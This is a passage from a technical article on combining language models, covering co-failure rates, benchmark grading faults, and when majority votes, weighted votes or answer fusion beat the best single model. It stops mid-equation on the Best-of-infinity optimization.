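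*When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight AI systems tried to repair damaged records. Either all eight received the same damaged version of a record, which acted as something like a common shock, or each received its own random version. The average failure rate was similar, at 59.9% with the same version and 59.2% with separate ones, but the proportion of records that all eight failed to repair was 7.0% with the same version and 4.6% with separate ones. This evidence is tentative because the study did not meet all its preset criteria for a confirmed result.

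### The estimate from June and its correction

In the June version, Chen compared the observed co-failure rate with the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The prediction came from a Gaussian copula, which combines the models' separate error rates into one joint distribution. It gives each model a hidden score on every question and counts the model as wrong if the score falls below a cut-off. Chen set the cut-offs to match each model's error rate, and set the correlations between the scores to match how often each pair of models fails together.

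The copula predicted that all 67 models would be wrong on 2.3% of the MATH-500 questions, or about eight, but Chen observed 17. A simpler version, with a single factor shared by all the models, predicted 2.1%. The observed rate was about 2.5 times that, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.7 to 3.4. Because there were only 17 such questions, the true co-failure rate could have been anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The excess grew with the number of models, from none for pairs to a factor of 2.5 for all 67, as would happen if a common shock made all the models fail together. Chen concluded that frontier models share blind spots that pairwise correlations miss.

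The best model's score of 83.6% should have raised doubts, since Liu's vote among four models had scored 95.6% on MATH-500. Chen went through the 17 questions and found grading faults in 16. Their reference answers had forms such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", which the grading program could not match with any model's reply. On the remaining question, a reply had been cut off.

The faults affected more than these 17 questions. The top score rose by 50 questions, and at most 17 of those can be ones that every model had supposedly missed. So the new top model must have lacked credit in the June results on at least 33 other questions, where another model got credit.

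If no reply can match a question's reference answer, every model is marked wrong, however many there are. The effect is that of a perfect common shock. The copula comparison correctly detected a common cause, which turned out to be in the grading. The confidence intervals did not reveal the problem because they account for chance in the choice of questions, but not for mistakes in grading the answers.

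The apparent co-failures also disappeared on three other tests, while the counts for MMLU-Pro and multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond stayed the same:

| Benchmark | All models wrong, June | All models wrong, after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard (the hardest level of MATH) | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
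| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

In the audited results, the models never all missed the same AIME question. Some programming problems have several correct outputs, and the shared failures on programming disappeared once Chen used checkers that accept any correct output. One MMLU-Pro question remained, and raters who didn't know its history also judged it ambiguous.

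The GPQA rows had supported one of the June version's main claims, that co-failure depends on a question's format rather than its subject. Chen had removed the answer options from GPQA-Diamond questions and used five language models to judge 18 models' replies. The co-failure rate rose from about zero to 12.7%. On the questions and models common to both formats, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. But most of the ten questions that all the models missed, such as one about which of several listed compounds has some property, could not be answered without their options.

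For the correction, Chen fixed a screening rule in advance and kept 54 questions that make sense without answer options. Each was answered correctly by at least one model, and accuracy changed little when the options were removed. The result still depends somewhat on the judging, since every model failed four of the questions when an answer counted as right only if all five judges accepted it.

The true rate of co-failures can be above zero even when a sample contains none. With none in 330 questions, the rate for similar questions could be as high as about 1.1%, and with none in 54 it could be as high as 6.6%. For MATH-500, Chen calculates that the best model's true accuracy could be as low as 95.2%, after allowing for its selection from 67 candidates on the same questions, so a gain of up to 4.8 points remains possible.

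### Faulty questions among the ones nobody solves

Chen's grading faults are an extreme case of a general problem. Even very strong models can fail on a faulty question, but they fail on few sound ones, so faulty questions make up a large share of those that every model gets wrong. Suppose that 2% of a test's questions have a wrong reference answer that no model gives, and that all the models fail on the same 1% of the sound questions. About two thirds of the questions that every model seems to get wrong are then faulty.

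*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) gives three reasons why a grader may mark an answer wrong: the model made a mistake, the grader failed to recognise a correct answer, or the question or its reference solution is flawed. Graders that follow fixed rules are especially likely to reject a correct answer written in a different but equivalent mathematical form.

*From Small to Large* audited its medical tests for defective questions. Claude Opus 5.5 answered each question and then assessed the official answer.

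| Questions | Number checked | Official answer doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| The four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| All twelve models right (random sample) | 60 | 0 |

The auditor judged 18 of the 65 doubtful answers in the first row to be wrong and one to be out of date. For the rest, it found that the question was ambiguous or flawed, or that another option was equally defensible.

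These figures may be too high because the auditor is a language model and may make the same mistakes as the models it was checking. On 94 of the 107 unsolved questions, at least eight models had agreed on an answer other than the official one. In 45 of the 59 cases where the auditor objected to the official answer, its own answer was the one the models had given. Clinicians would have to review the questions to determine which answers are right.

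The case in the second row can make the possible gain look larger than it is. If the best model is right but the official answer is wrong, a weaker model that happens to choose the official answer is marked correct. The question then counts as one that a better rule for combining the models could have gotten right, even though the weaker model's answer is wrong.

Mathematics tests have similar faults. Earlier research cited by the Stanford project *fantastic bugs* found that up to 5% of GSM8K questions are flawed. The project distinguishes ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and grading problems. Revising the test moved the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place among the models compared.

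Limits on reply length can also make it look as if every model gets a question wrong. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on 51,689 questions and at first found that all four failed the same 17%. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the study limited replies to 256 tokens, and 65% of them hit the limit. The grader, another language model, gave full marks to only 58.3% of the largest model's MMLU replies, although that model had chosen the right option 82.1% of the time.

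Grading can also hide questions that every model gets wrong. On medical questions, the same grader gave the largest model a score of 88.8%, although the model chose the correct option 83.3% of the time. The grader had given credit to some well-written replies that ended in the wrong choice. The true share of medical questions that every model gets wrong may therefore be higher than the 3.0% found with this grader.

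Some researchers now recheck questions that every model, or all but one, gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong reference answers, while the other questions were hard, depended on images or referred to earlier questions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), by a group of mathematicians, sent each problem that no model had solved back to its author for another review.

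### Votes that the limit does not bind

Chen's models each answered a question once, at temperature zero. A limit measured this way doesn't apply to a vote that draws many samples from each model, because a model that is wrong in one sample may be right in another. If member $i$ gives the right answer with probability $p_i$ and supplies $n_i$ samples, the chance that every sample is wrong is

$$\prod_i(1-p_i)^{n_i}.$$

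Suppose again that three models each give the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and that this wrong answer is different for each model. If each model returns its most common answer, all three are wrong, and the question counts as a co-failure. With eight random samples from each model, the chance that all 24 are wrong is about one in 200,000, and a vote over enough samples from all three will almost certainly pick the right answer.

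Coverage, the share of questions that at least one sample answers correctly, is an upper limit on a vote's accuracy. With many samples, this limit becomes too high to be useful, since nearly every question gets at least one right answer. Minerva's vote on MATH, for example, scored 41 points below its coverage. For a large vote, the accuracy that voting approaches as samples are added is more useful.

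Methods that produce new answers, such as fusion, can also exceed $1-\beta$. Chen includes debate among the methods that the limit covers, but the limit applies to debate only if the co-failure rate is measured on the answers after the debate, because models that were all wrong at first may correct themselves after reading each other's answers.

### How much of the possible gain the models achieved

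In the June version, Chen also tested several ways of combining models. One was a trained router that chose a model for each question based on its wording and subject area. The router achieved only about 9% of the possible gain, and the confidence interval included zero.

A cascade was better at saving money. It took five answers from the cheap model GPT-5-nano and sent the question to Claude Opus 4.8 if the answers disagreed too much. GPT-5-nano scored 74.8% alone and Opus 92.1%. On held-out questions, the cascade was 11.4 points more accurate than sending randomly chosen questions to Opus at the same cost. It was worth using for accuracy targets between the two models' scores, where it cost less than sending every question to Opus.

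Two other experiments tested whether different models do better together than the best one alone. In one, Chen chose six models with similar accuracies on MMLU-Pro, between 74% and 86.5%, and compared three answers from different models with three samples from the best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between samples from the best model.

The mixed group won by 2.7 points on average. Chen divided the stored samples in 60 random ways, and the lead ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points. All 60 divisions reuse the same answers, so they are not separate confirmations. Another way of combining the answers gave a smaller lead that was not statistically significant.

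On MATH-500, the correlation between models was higher, at 0.59, and the lead was 2.0 points, which was not significant. That lead was also calculated from the faulty June grading, and the September correction does not give a new figure. The MMLU-Pro result is less likely to be affected by this fault, because a grader only has to recognise the chosen letter.

The other experiment did not match the models for accuracy. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's plain majority vote with its best member. The vote lost by an average of 10 points on a hard set of questions and by 2 points on an easy one, where the models had little room to differ. Less correlated groups seemed to do somewhat better on the hard set, but each model appears in 91 of the groups, so the 455 results are far from independent. Once Chen allowed for this, the data were also consistent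 with no link between correlation and performance. The average loss was more certain, and Chen attributes it to groups in which two weaker models outvoted a stronger one.

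## When weaker members lower the result

Two weaker models can outvote a stronger one, which is how Josef Chen explained the losses in the groups of three. But a weaker model can also help, because it sometimes has the right answer when the strongest model doesn't. A short calculation shows how much weaker it can be before including it lowers the vote's overall accuracy.

### How accurate the partners have to be

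Take three voters who answer independently, on questions with two possible answers. The strongest model is right with probability $p$, and each of its two partners is right with probability $q$. If at least one partner agrees with the strongest model, its answer wins. The vote can therefore differ from the strongest model's answer only when both partners choose the other option. They correct an error in this way with probability $(1-p)q^2$ and introduce one with probability $p(1-q)^2$. The vote beats the strongest model if the first number is larger, which means

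$$\frac{p}{1-p}<\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2.$$

The left side is the odds that the strongest model is right. A model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so two equally accurate partners each need odds better than 3 to 1, or an accuracy above 75%. Two partners at 80% raise accuracy from 90% to 92.8%, while two at 70% lower it to 86.8%.

| Strongest model | Each partner must exceed | Partner's error rate at that point, relative to the strongest model's |
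|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.1% | 1.1 times |
| 80% | 66.7% | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 75.0% | 2.5 times |
| 95% | 81.3% | 3.7 times |
| 99% | 90.9% | 9.1 times |

A very accurate model can therefore gain from voting with models that make several times as many mistakes, as long as all the models' mistakes are independent.

If the strongest model's two partners differ in accuracy, the vote beats the strongest model only when the product of the partners' odds of being right exceeds the strongest model's odds. Two 90% models therefore gain from any third voter that is right more than half the time, because the third vote matters only when the two strong models disagree. One weak member does much less harm than two. Adding more voters can also make up for low accuracy, but it takes about 40 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time to match one who is right 90% of the time.

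### Correlated errors raise the bar

Real models get many of the same questions right and many of the same questions wrong. On those questions, the vote gives the same result as the strongest model alone. The other models can therefore improve the result only on the remaining questions, where all the models, including the strongest, are less reliable.

Suppose all three models always get the easy questions right and answer the hard questions independently. Suppose also that the strongest model is right 90% of the time overall. For the table, we apply the break-even formula to the hard questions, then convert the result to overall accuracy.

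| Share of easy questions | Strongest model on the rest | Each partner must exceed on the rest | Each partner must exceed overall | Error correlation at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 50% | 80% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| 70% | 66.7% | 58.6% | 87.6% | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 0.44 |

In the last row, a partner would have to be more accurate than the strongest model to help, so no weaker model can. The correlation in that row is slightly below the 0.47 that Liu measured between models from different developers.

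Correlation between just the two partners also raises the accuracy they need for the vote to beat the strongest model. If that correlation is 0.5 and both are independent of the strongest model, each must exceed 84.9% accuracy instead of 75%. In the extreme case, the partners are near-copies that almost always vote together, so the majority answer is almost always theirs, even when the better model disagrees.

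### Scattered wrong answers lower it

On a question with many possible answers, two partners can both be wrong without agreeing. If ties go to the strongest model, two different wrong answers leave its answer in place, so the partners can overturn a correct answer only by making the same mistake. Let $m$ be the chance that two wrong partners give the same answer. The condition becomes

$$m\,\frac{p}{1-p}<\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2.$$

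Correct answers always match each other, so the partners are as able as before to fix the strongest model's errors. For a 90% model and independent errors, the bar falls as follows:

| Chance that two wrong answers match | Each partner must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% (two-option question) | 75.0% |
| 50% | 68.0% |
| 25% | 60.0% |
| 10% | 48.7% |

Matching rates of 10% to 25% are close to those found among one model's wrong answers on AIME, and 50% is close to the rate at which different models gave the same wrong answer on MATH. At a matching rate of 25%, breaking ties at random raises the bar from 60% to about 70%, because a correct answer from the strongest model then loses two-thirds of three-way ties.

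In mathematics, models tend to miss the same questions, which makes weaker partners less useful, but their wrong answers often differ, which makes them more useful. If 70% of the questions are easy for every model and wrong answers match a quarter of the time, a model with 90% accuracy gains only from partners above 82.4%, so partners a few points weaker can help but partners 15 points weaker cannot. At the 82.4% threshold, the error correlations are between 0.36 and 0.50, similar to those measured on AIME. This agrees with Ma and Zhang's results on contest problems, where adding a model 12 to 15 points weaker gained almost nothing, although they used a different rule for combining two models.

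### Twelve models on medical questions

*From Small to Large* tested voting among models of very different strength on 3,076 medical questions. Each question has three or four options, so models often choose the same wrong answer. The vote among all twelve models cost about ten times as much as the best model alone and scored slightly lower, though the difference in score is well within chance (McNemar's test, $p=0.47$).

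The twelve models include a larger and a smaller one from each of six providers. The study also ran separate votes among the six larger models and among the six smaller ones. The averages below are calculated from the study's scores for the individual models.

| Voters | Range of accuracies | Average member | Best member | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 65.2–88.3% | 81.6% | 88.3% | 88.0% |
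| Six larger models | 83.7–88.3% | 85.9% | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| Six smaller models | 65.2–86.8% | 77.2% | 86.8% | 85.1% |

The larger models score within five points of each other, and their vote beat the best of them by 0.7 points. The smaller models' scores span more than 21 points, and their vote was 1.7 points below the best small model. Ties went to the highest-ranked model, so the loss came from weaker models that agreed on the same wrong option.

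The same pattern appears within the smaller group. On PubMedQA, where models answer yes, no or maybe to a question about a research abstract, the six models scored within six points of each other, and the vote scored 0.8 points below the best of them. On MedBullets, a set of clinical cases, their scores were 31 points apart, and the vote scored 3.9 points below the best model.

The gain among the larger models is less certain than the pattern suggests. If the vote and the best model differ on a tenth of the questions, a test with 3,076 questions can reliably detect only leads of about 1.6 points or more. When the researchers replaced the two models of undisclosed size with open-weight ones, the vote again led by 0.7 points, 87.5% against 86.8%. But four of the six models were the same, so this is only partly a new test.

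At the prices the study recorded, asking all six larger models cost about eight times as much as asking the best one. The best possible group, four models picked in hindsight, beat the best single model by only 1.1 points, so no way of choosing members for a plain vote could have gained more on these questions.

### Gains over the average member

The twelve-model vote was 6.4 points better than the average member and slightly worse than the best. Much of the theory of combining models concerns the comparison with the average member, and readers can easily mistake its encouraging results for claims about beating the best one.

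Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, studied majority votes among classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of $K$ categories. They measure the benefit of voting by the ensemble improvement rate. If $\bar L$ is the average error rate of the members and $L_{\text{vote}}$ is the error rate of the vote, this is

$$\text{EIR}=\frac{\bar L-L_{\text{vote}}}{\bar L},$$

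the fraction of the average member's errors that voting removes. In general it can be as low as $-1$, meaning that the vote makes twice as many errors as its average member. The researchers rule this out with a condition they call competence. Let $W$ be the share of members that are wrong on a question. For every $t$ from 0 to one half, competence requires

$$P\bigl(t\le W<\tfrac12\bigr)\;\ge\;P\bigl(\tfrac12\le W\le 1-t\bigr).$$

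Questions on which a minority of at least a given size is wrong must be at least as common as questions on which a minority of at least that size is right. When this condition holds, the vote is never less accurate than the average member. Theisen and colleagues summarise this as competent ensembles never hurting performance, but the vote can still be less accurate than the best member.

They also relate the gain to disagreement. Let $D$ be the average share of questions on which two members give different answers. The disagreement-error ratio is $\text{DER}=D/\bar L$, and for competent members

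$$\text{DER}\;\ge\;\text{EIR}\;\ge\;\frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\text{DER}-\frac{3K-4}{K}.$$

With two categories, the lower limit is $\text{DER}-1$. If the members are wrong 20% of the time on average and disagree on 28% of questions, the ratio is 1.4, so voting removes at least 40% of the errors and the vote is wrong at most 12% of the time. If they disagree on only 10% of questions, the ratio is 0.5, and the vote is wrong at least 10% of the time. The same amount of disagreement therefore helps more among accurate models than among poor ones, which disagree often just because they are often wrong.

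To beat its best member, a vote needs an improvement rate (the share of the average member's errors that it removes) above $1-L_{\text{best}}/\bar L$, where $L_{\text{best}}$ is the best member's error rate and $\bar L$ is the average. In the medical test, the vote beat the best model only in the group where it improved least on the average member. Voting among all twelve models removed 35% of the average member's errors, but it needed to remove 37% to match the best model. Voting among the six smaller models also removed 35% but needed to remove 42%. Voting among the six larger models removed only 22%, which was enough because it needed to remove 17%.

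Theisen and colleagues mostly avoid this problem in their experiments because they combine versions of one kind of model that differ in their random starting points or training samples. Such members tend to be about equally accurate, so beating the average is nearly the same as beating the best. In six of eight settings, the correlation between the disagreement-error ratio and the improvement rate was at least 0.96. Large networks that fitted their training data perfectly disagreed little relative to their error rates and gained little from voting. For 25 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, the ratio was below 1 on all seven language tasks. Models from different companies differ in more ways than these copies, so their ratios may be higher, but their accuracies also vary more.

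### Why measures of diversity predict so little

Choosing members that differ as much as possible gave disappointing results when researchers tried it with simpler classifiers, long before language models. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compared ten ways of calculating diversity from a record of which questions each classifier gets right. The measures include error correlation, the share of questions on which exactly one of two classifiers is right, and the share on which both are wrong (the double-fault measure).

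The first tests used simulated groups whose members were all about equally accurate, at 60% or 70%, and in which every pair was about equally dependent. Across these groups, all ten measures closely tracked the vote's gain over the best member, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.99 in magnitude.

Next they kept the members equally accurate but let the dependence vary between pairs. They listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers could each get exactly 18 of 30 questions right. The correlations with the gain fell to between 0.51 and 0.74. One of the groups shows why:

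| Who is right | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| All three | 7 |
| Exactly two | 10 |
| Exactly one | 13 |
| None | 0 |

The average correlation between the members' errors is slightly negative, at −0.06, and at least one member is right on every question. Yet the vote gets only 17 questions right, one fewer than each member alone. The group has plenty of diversity, but too often one member is right while the other two are wrong. The group also fails the competence condition, because two members are wrong on 13 questions and only one is wrong on ten.

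Finally, Kuncheva and Whitaker used real measurements of breast tumours from 569 patients. They built 14,700 groups of three classifiers, giving each member a different part of the measurements. No diversity measure had a correlation above 0.38 with the majority vote's gain over the best member, and they concluded that the measures had "no useful predictive value". The gains and losses were at most a few percentage points, which made them hard to predict, but most tests of cross-model voting report differences of that size.

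A more basic weakness of several measures is that they treat right and wrong answers symmetrically. For example, a measure based on how evenly the votes split gives three classifiers the highest possible diversity whether two are always right and one is always wrong, or the reverse, even though the majority vote is always right in the first case and always wrong in the second. In the tests on two further data sets, the double-fault measure and another that counts simultaneous failures tended to be the most closely related to the vote's accuracy. Both improve when the members become more accurate as well as more different, so they partly measure accuracy.

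Differences between members can still help. Three classifiers that each fail on a separate third of the questions are right 67% of the time alone, while their majority vote is always right. Independent errors would give only 74%. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, likewise found that dependent classifiers can improve dramatically on their individual accuracy. But the average amount of difference doesn't show whether the errors are spread out in this useful way. Josef Chen's groups of language models also showed no clear link between lower correlation and a better vote.

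### Six answers from the best model

The quality of the members also matters when a language model reads all the answers and writes a new one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) popularized this form of fusion. Its system arranges several models in layers, and each model reads all the answers from the layer before it. Using only open models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow everyday instructions, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni. Many readers took this as evidence that different models complement each other.

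In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models need to be different. In their version, Self-MoA, the best model writes all the answers and one model merges them. They took six open models whose individual AlpacaEval scores ranged from 25.4% to 53.1%. Merging one answer from each gave 59.1%, while merging six answers from the best of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B, gave 65.7%. Both results beat the best model alone, but replacing the weaker models' answers with more from the strongest one added 6.6 points.

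The next experiment used three small models with different specialities: Qwen2-7B-Instruct for general knowledge, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for programming and Qwen2-Math-7B for mathematics. Li and colleagues tried 13 mixtures of six answers, with Qwen2-7B-Instruct merging the answers, and compared them with six answers from the best model for each test. In CRUX, one of the tests, models predict the input or output of short pieces of code.

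| Test | Best model, one answer | Best of 13 mixtures | Six answers from the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| CRUX | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| MATH | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

The single-model version scored higher on all three tests, though by only 0.1 points on MMLU. The mathematics row also shows how merging differs from voting. Merging six answers from the best model gave a lower score than using one of its answers directly, probably because the merging model was much weaker, scoring 53.8% on MATH by itself. When the mathematics model merged its own answers, it scored 69.8%, almost the same as with a single answer. That run could merge only three shortened answers because the model can't read longer inputs.

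A plain vote has no such bottleneck, since it only counts answers. A single bad solution changes a vote only if it tips the count, but it may lead a model that reads it to a wrong answer. In *Ensembling Large Language Models with Process Reward-Guided Tree Search*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran Mixture-of-Agents with four small models on MATH-500. It scored 22.2%, although three of the models scored between 28.6% and 40.4% on their own with one greedy answer. The experiments by Li and colleagues therefore support the general trade-off between how accurate the models are and how much they differ, but their numbers don't apply to a vote.

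### How much quality and diversity each contribute

Li and colleagues measured this trade with a regression. For each test they assembled about 70 sets of six answers by changing the mixture of models and the temperature. The quality of a set is the average accuracy of the models in it. Its diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different texts the six answers contain. They then fitted the merged answer's accuracy $t$ to

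$$t=\alpha\,q+\beta\,d+\gamma,$$

where $q$ and $d$ are quality and diversity, each in units of its standard deviation.

| Test | Effect of quality ($\alpha$) | Effect of diversity ($\beta$) | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 | 76% |

Quality and diversity both had positive effects on every test, so more varied answers did help when quality stayed the same. On MATH, one standard deviation of extra diversity was associated with 2.8 more points of accuracy. But quality mattered more, and the two usually conflicted in these sets, because variety came from adding a weaker model or raising the temperature. The ratio of the two effects depends on how widely quality and diversity varied among the sets, all of which came from the same three models, so it won't necessarily hold for other sets.

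Mixing models did win in a few cases. Li and colleagues combined the three tests into one without telling the system which test each question came from, so no single model was best for everything. Six answers from the programming model, which had the highest average score, gave 59.7%. Three answers each from the programming and mathematics models gave 60.0%, and a split of four and two gave 59.9%. These leads of 0.35 and 0.17 points are weak evidence because they are the best results from 13 attempts, but a mixture should help most in this situation. Using the best model for each test, which requires knowing which test each question came from, scored much higher, at 62.7%.

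They also took two models that were almost equally accurate on MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B (66.4%) and Qwen2-7B (66.2%), and had Qwen2 merge the answers:

| Answers merged by Qwen2-7B | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Six from Qwen2-7B | 69.0% |
| Three from each | 70.7% |
| Six from Llama-3.1-8B | 71.3% |

The best run used six answers from Llama, and Li and colleagues count this as another win for a single model. Qwen2 wrote the final answer, though, so that run also involved two models. The only run with a single model throughout came last. The result is at least as consistent with the view that a second model of equal strength helps as with the opposite view.

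In a final comparison, the researchers merged 30 answers from Qwen2-7B on MMLU, then added answers from a second model, holding almost everything else constant. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which was as accurate as Qwen2-7B, raised the score by about 2 points. Adding DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which was 5 points less accurate, lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

### Different prompts instead of different models

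Another way to make votes differ is to give one model several prompts, each suggesting a different strategy. Every vote comes from the same strong model, so in principle this adds variety without adding weaker members. Experiments for AIMO 3, a mathematics competition for AI systems, tested this on 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. With eight votes per problem, using the same prompt for every vote solved 39.3 problems on average, and no set of varied prompts did better. The suggested strategies were often worse than the model's usual approach, so they lowered accuracy more than their variety raised it. A smaller model with the same number of votes scored 8 points lower, a much larger difference than any prompt made.

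These experiments never mixed models within one vote, so they don't show whether a second strong model would have helped. There was some room for improvement, since the best voting run solved 42 problems while about 45.5 had at least one correct answer among 20 attempts, a selection loss of about 3.5.

The experiments also appeared to show that varied prompts were unnecessary, because sampling at a high temperature already made the errors uncorrelated. The evidence was an estimate of the correlation between votes on each problem, which came out slightly negative. But this estimate is always negative, whatever the votes are. Let $x_i$ be 1 if vote $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\bar x$ be the share of the $N$ votes on that problem that are right. The estimate averages the products of the deviations over all pairs of votes and divides by the variance:

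$$\hat\rho=\frac{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\bar x(1-\bar x)}.$$

Deviations from an average add up to zero, so the square of their sum is zero too. Writing out that square gives

$$0=\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2+\sum_{i\ne j}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x).$$

The first sum equals $N\bar x(1-\bar x)$, so the second must equal $-N\bar x(1-\bar x)$. Substituting this into the estimate leaves

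$$\hat\rho=-\frac{1}{N-1}.$$

With eight votes, the result is $-1/7$, or about −0.14, on every problem where some votes are right and others wrong. It would be the same even if half the votes were copies of the other half, so it can't be used to tell whether the errors are correlated.

The correlation that matters for a test score must be measured across problems, where differences in difficulty usually make it positive. The AIMO 3 scores are still good evidence that these prompts didn't help, but they don't rule out shared errors in the votes that could still be removed.

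## Choosing the models and weighting their votes

A weaker model harms a vote less if its answers count for less. If voters make independent mistakes, a simple formula gives the best weight for each. Language models share many mistakes, so researchers have looked for other ways to set the weights and decide which models to include.

### Log-odds weights

Nitzan and Paroush published the classical rule in 1982, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013) recount in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that voter $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The most accurate way to combine the votes is to give each one the weight

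$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and return the answer with the larger total. With natural logarithms, the weights are:

| Accuracy | Odds of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 0.20 |

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. When the votes are independent, these factors can be multiplied, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

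One vote from a 90% model weighs the same as two from 75% models. That is why a 90% model exactly broke even when it joined two 75% models in a plain vote of three. It would take eleven 55% models, all agreeing, to overrule the 90% model.

In a vote among one model of each accuracy in the table, the 90% model outweighs the other two combined. The weighted vote therefore always returns that model's answer and scores 90%, whereas a plain vote would score 84%. Weighting prevents the drop in accuracy here, but the result is no better than using the 90% model alone.

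Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the rule to $K$ options. If a wrong voter is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options, the best weight is

$$w_i=\log\frac{(K-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

With four options, the three weights become 3.30, 2.20 and 1.30. The two weaker models now have a combined weight of 3.50, so they outvote the strongest when they agree. Their agreement counts for more because two wrong models choose the same option only one time in three. The weighted vote scores 90.75%, slightly more than the best model. Ai and colleagues prove that the weighted vote beats the best model whenever that model's weight is less than the sum of the others' weights.

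Adding possible answers raises every weight by the same amount, so the weights become more equal in relative terms. An AIME problem has a thousand possible answers, which would make the weights 9.1, 8.0 and 7.1, close to a plain vote. Wrong answers on AIME match far more often than random numbers would, so the weights should depend more on accuracy than these do.

### Why the formula fails for language models

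Multiplying the odds counts shared evidence more than once. Suppose a model with 90% accuracy votes on two-option questions with two identical models that have 80% accuracy. The identical models each have a weight of 1.39, so together they outweigh the better model's 2.20 and decide every question. The weighted vote scores 80%, ten points less than the best model alone.

A single accuracy figure also hides differences between types of questions. Suppose model A is right on 95% of algebra questions and 55% of geometry questions, model B is the reverse, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model is 75% accurate overall, so they get equal weights and every disagreement is a tie. If the weights were set separately for each subject, the stronger model would get 2.94 and the weaker one 0.20, and the vote would score 95%.

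Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, measured how well log-odds weights work in practice. They turned multiple-choice questions into yes/no queries ("Is the answer X?") and told the models to reply without reasoning. They used 80% of the queries to estimate each model's accuracy and the rest to test the vote.

| System | MedMCQA (medicine), 12 models | MMLU, 13 models |
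|---|---|---|
| Best model alone | 82.9% | 84.9% |
| Plain vote | 81.1% | 82.6% |
| Log-odds vote | 81.8% | 83.9% |

Weighting the votes closed less than half of the gap between the plain vote and the best model on MedMCQA, and a little over half on MMLU. Neither the plain nor the weighted vote beat the best model.

### Best-of-∞: finding the best mixture

Best-of-∞ (Komiyama et al., ICLR 2026) takes a different approach. It treats a model's weight as its share of the samples, and looks for the weights that get the most questions right as the number of samples grows without limit. It uses the answers each model gives to each question, so it doesn't have to assume that the models' errors are independent.

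The correct answer to a question wins if its weighted share of the samples is larger than that of every wrong answer. Each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the weights, so the weights that make the correct answer win form a polytope, a region with flat sides. This region is an interval for two models and a polygon for three. Each question has its own region, and the best weights lie in as many of them as possible.

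With two models, one number describes the mixture: model A's share $w$. Here is an invented test with three questions.

| Question | Model A | Model B | The correct answer wins if $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct 50%, wrong 30% | correct 10%, same wrong answer 70% | above 75% |
| 2 | correct 20%, wrong 50% | correct 60%, same wrong answer 20% | below 57% |
| 3 | correct 40%, wrong 45% | correct 40%, different wrong answer 45% | between 11% and 89% |

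On question 2, for example, the correct answer gets $60-40w$ percent of the samples and the wrong one gets $20+30w$, so the correct one wins if $w<4/7$. Each model alone gets one question right. No mixture gets all three right, because questions 1 and 2 require incompatible weights. But a mixture gets two right if $w$ is between 11% and 57% or between 75% and 89%.

As $w$ rises from 0 to 100%, the number of correct answers goes from one to two, back to one, up to two and down to one again. A search that improves the weights in small steps can therefore get stuck. Komiyama and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program instead. It has a variable $y_q$ for each question, equal to 1 if the program counts the question as correct and 0 otherwise. Writing $p_{i,q}(a)$ for the probability that model $i$ gives answer $a$ to question $q$, and $c_q$ for the correct answer, the problem is to

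$$\text{maximize}\ \sum_q y_q\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i\bigl[p_{i,q}(c_q)-p_{i,q}(a)\bigr]\ge -m(1-y_q)$$

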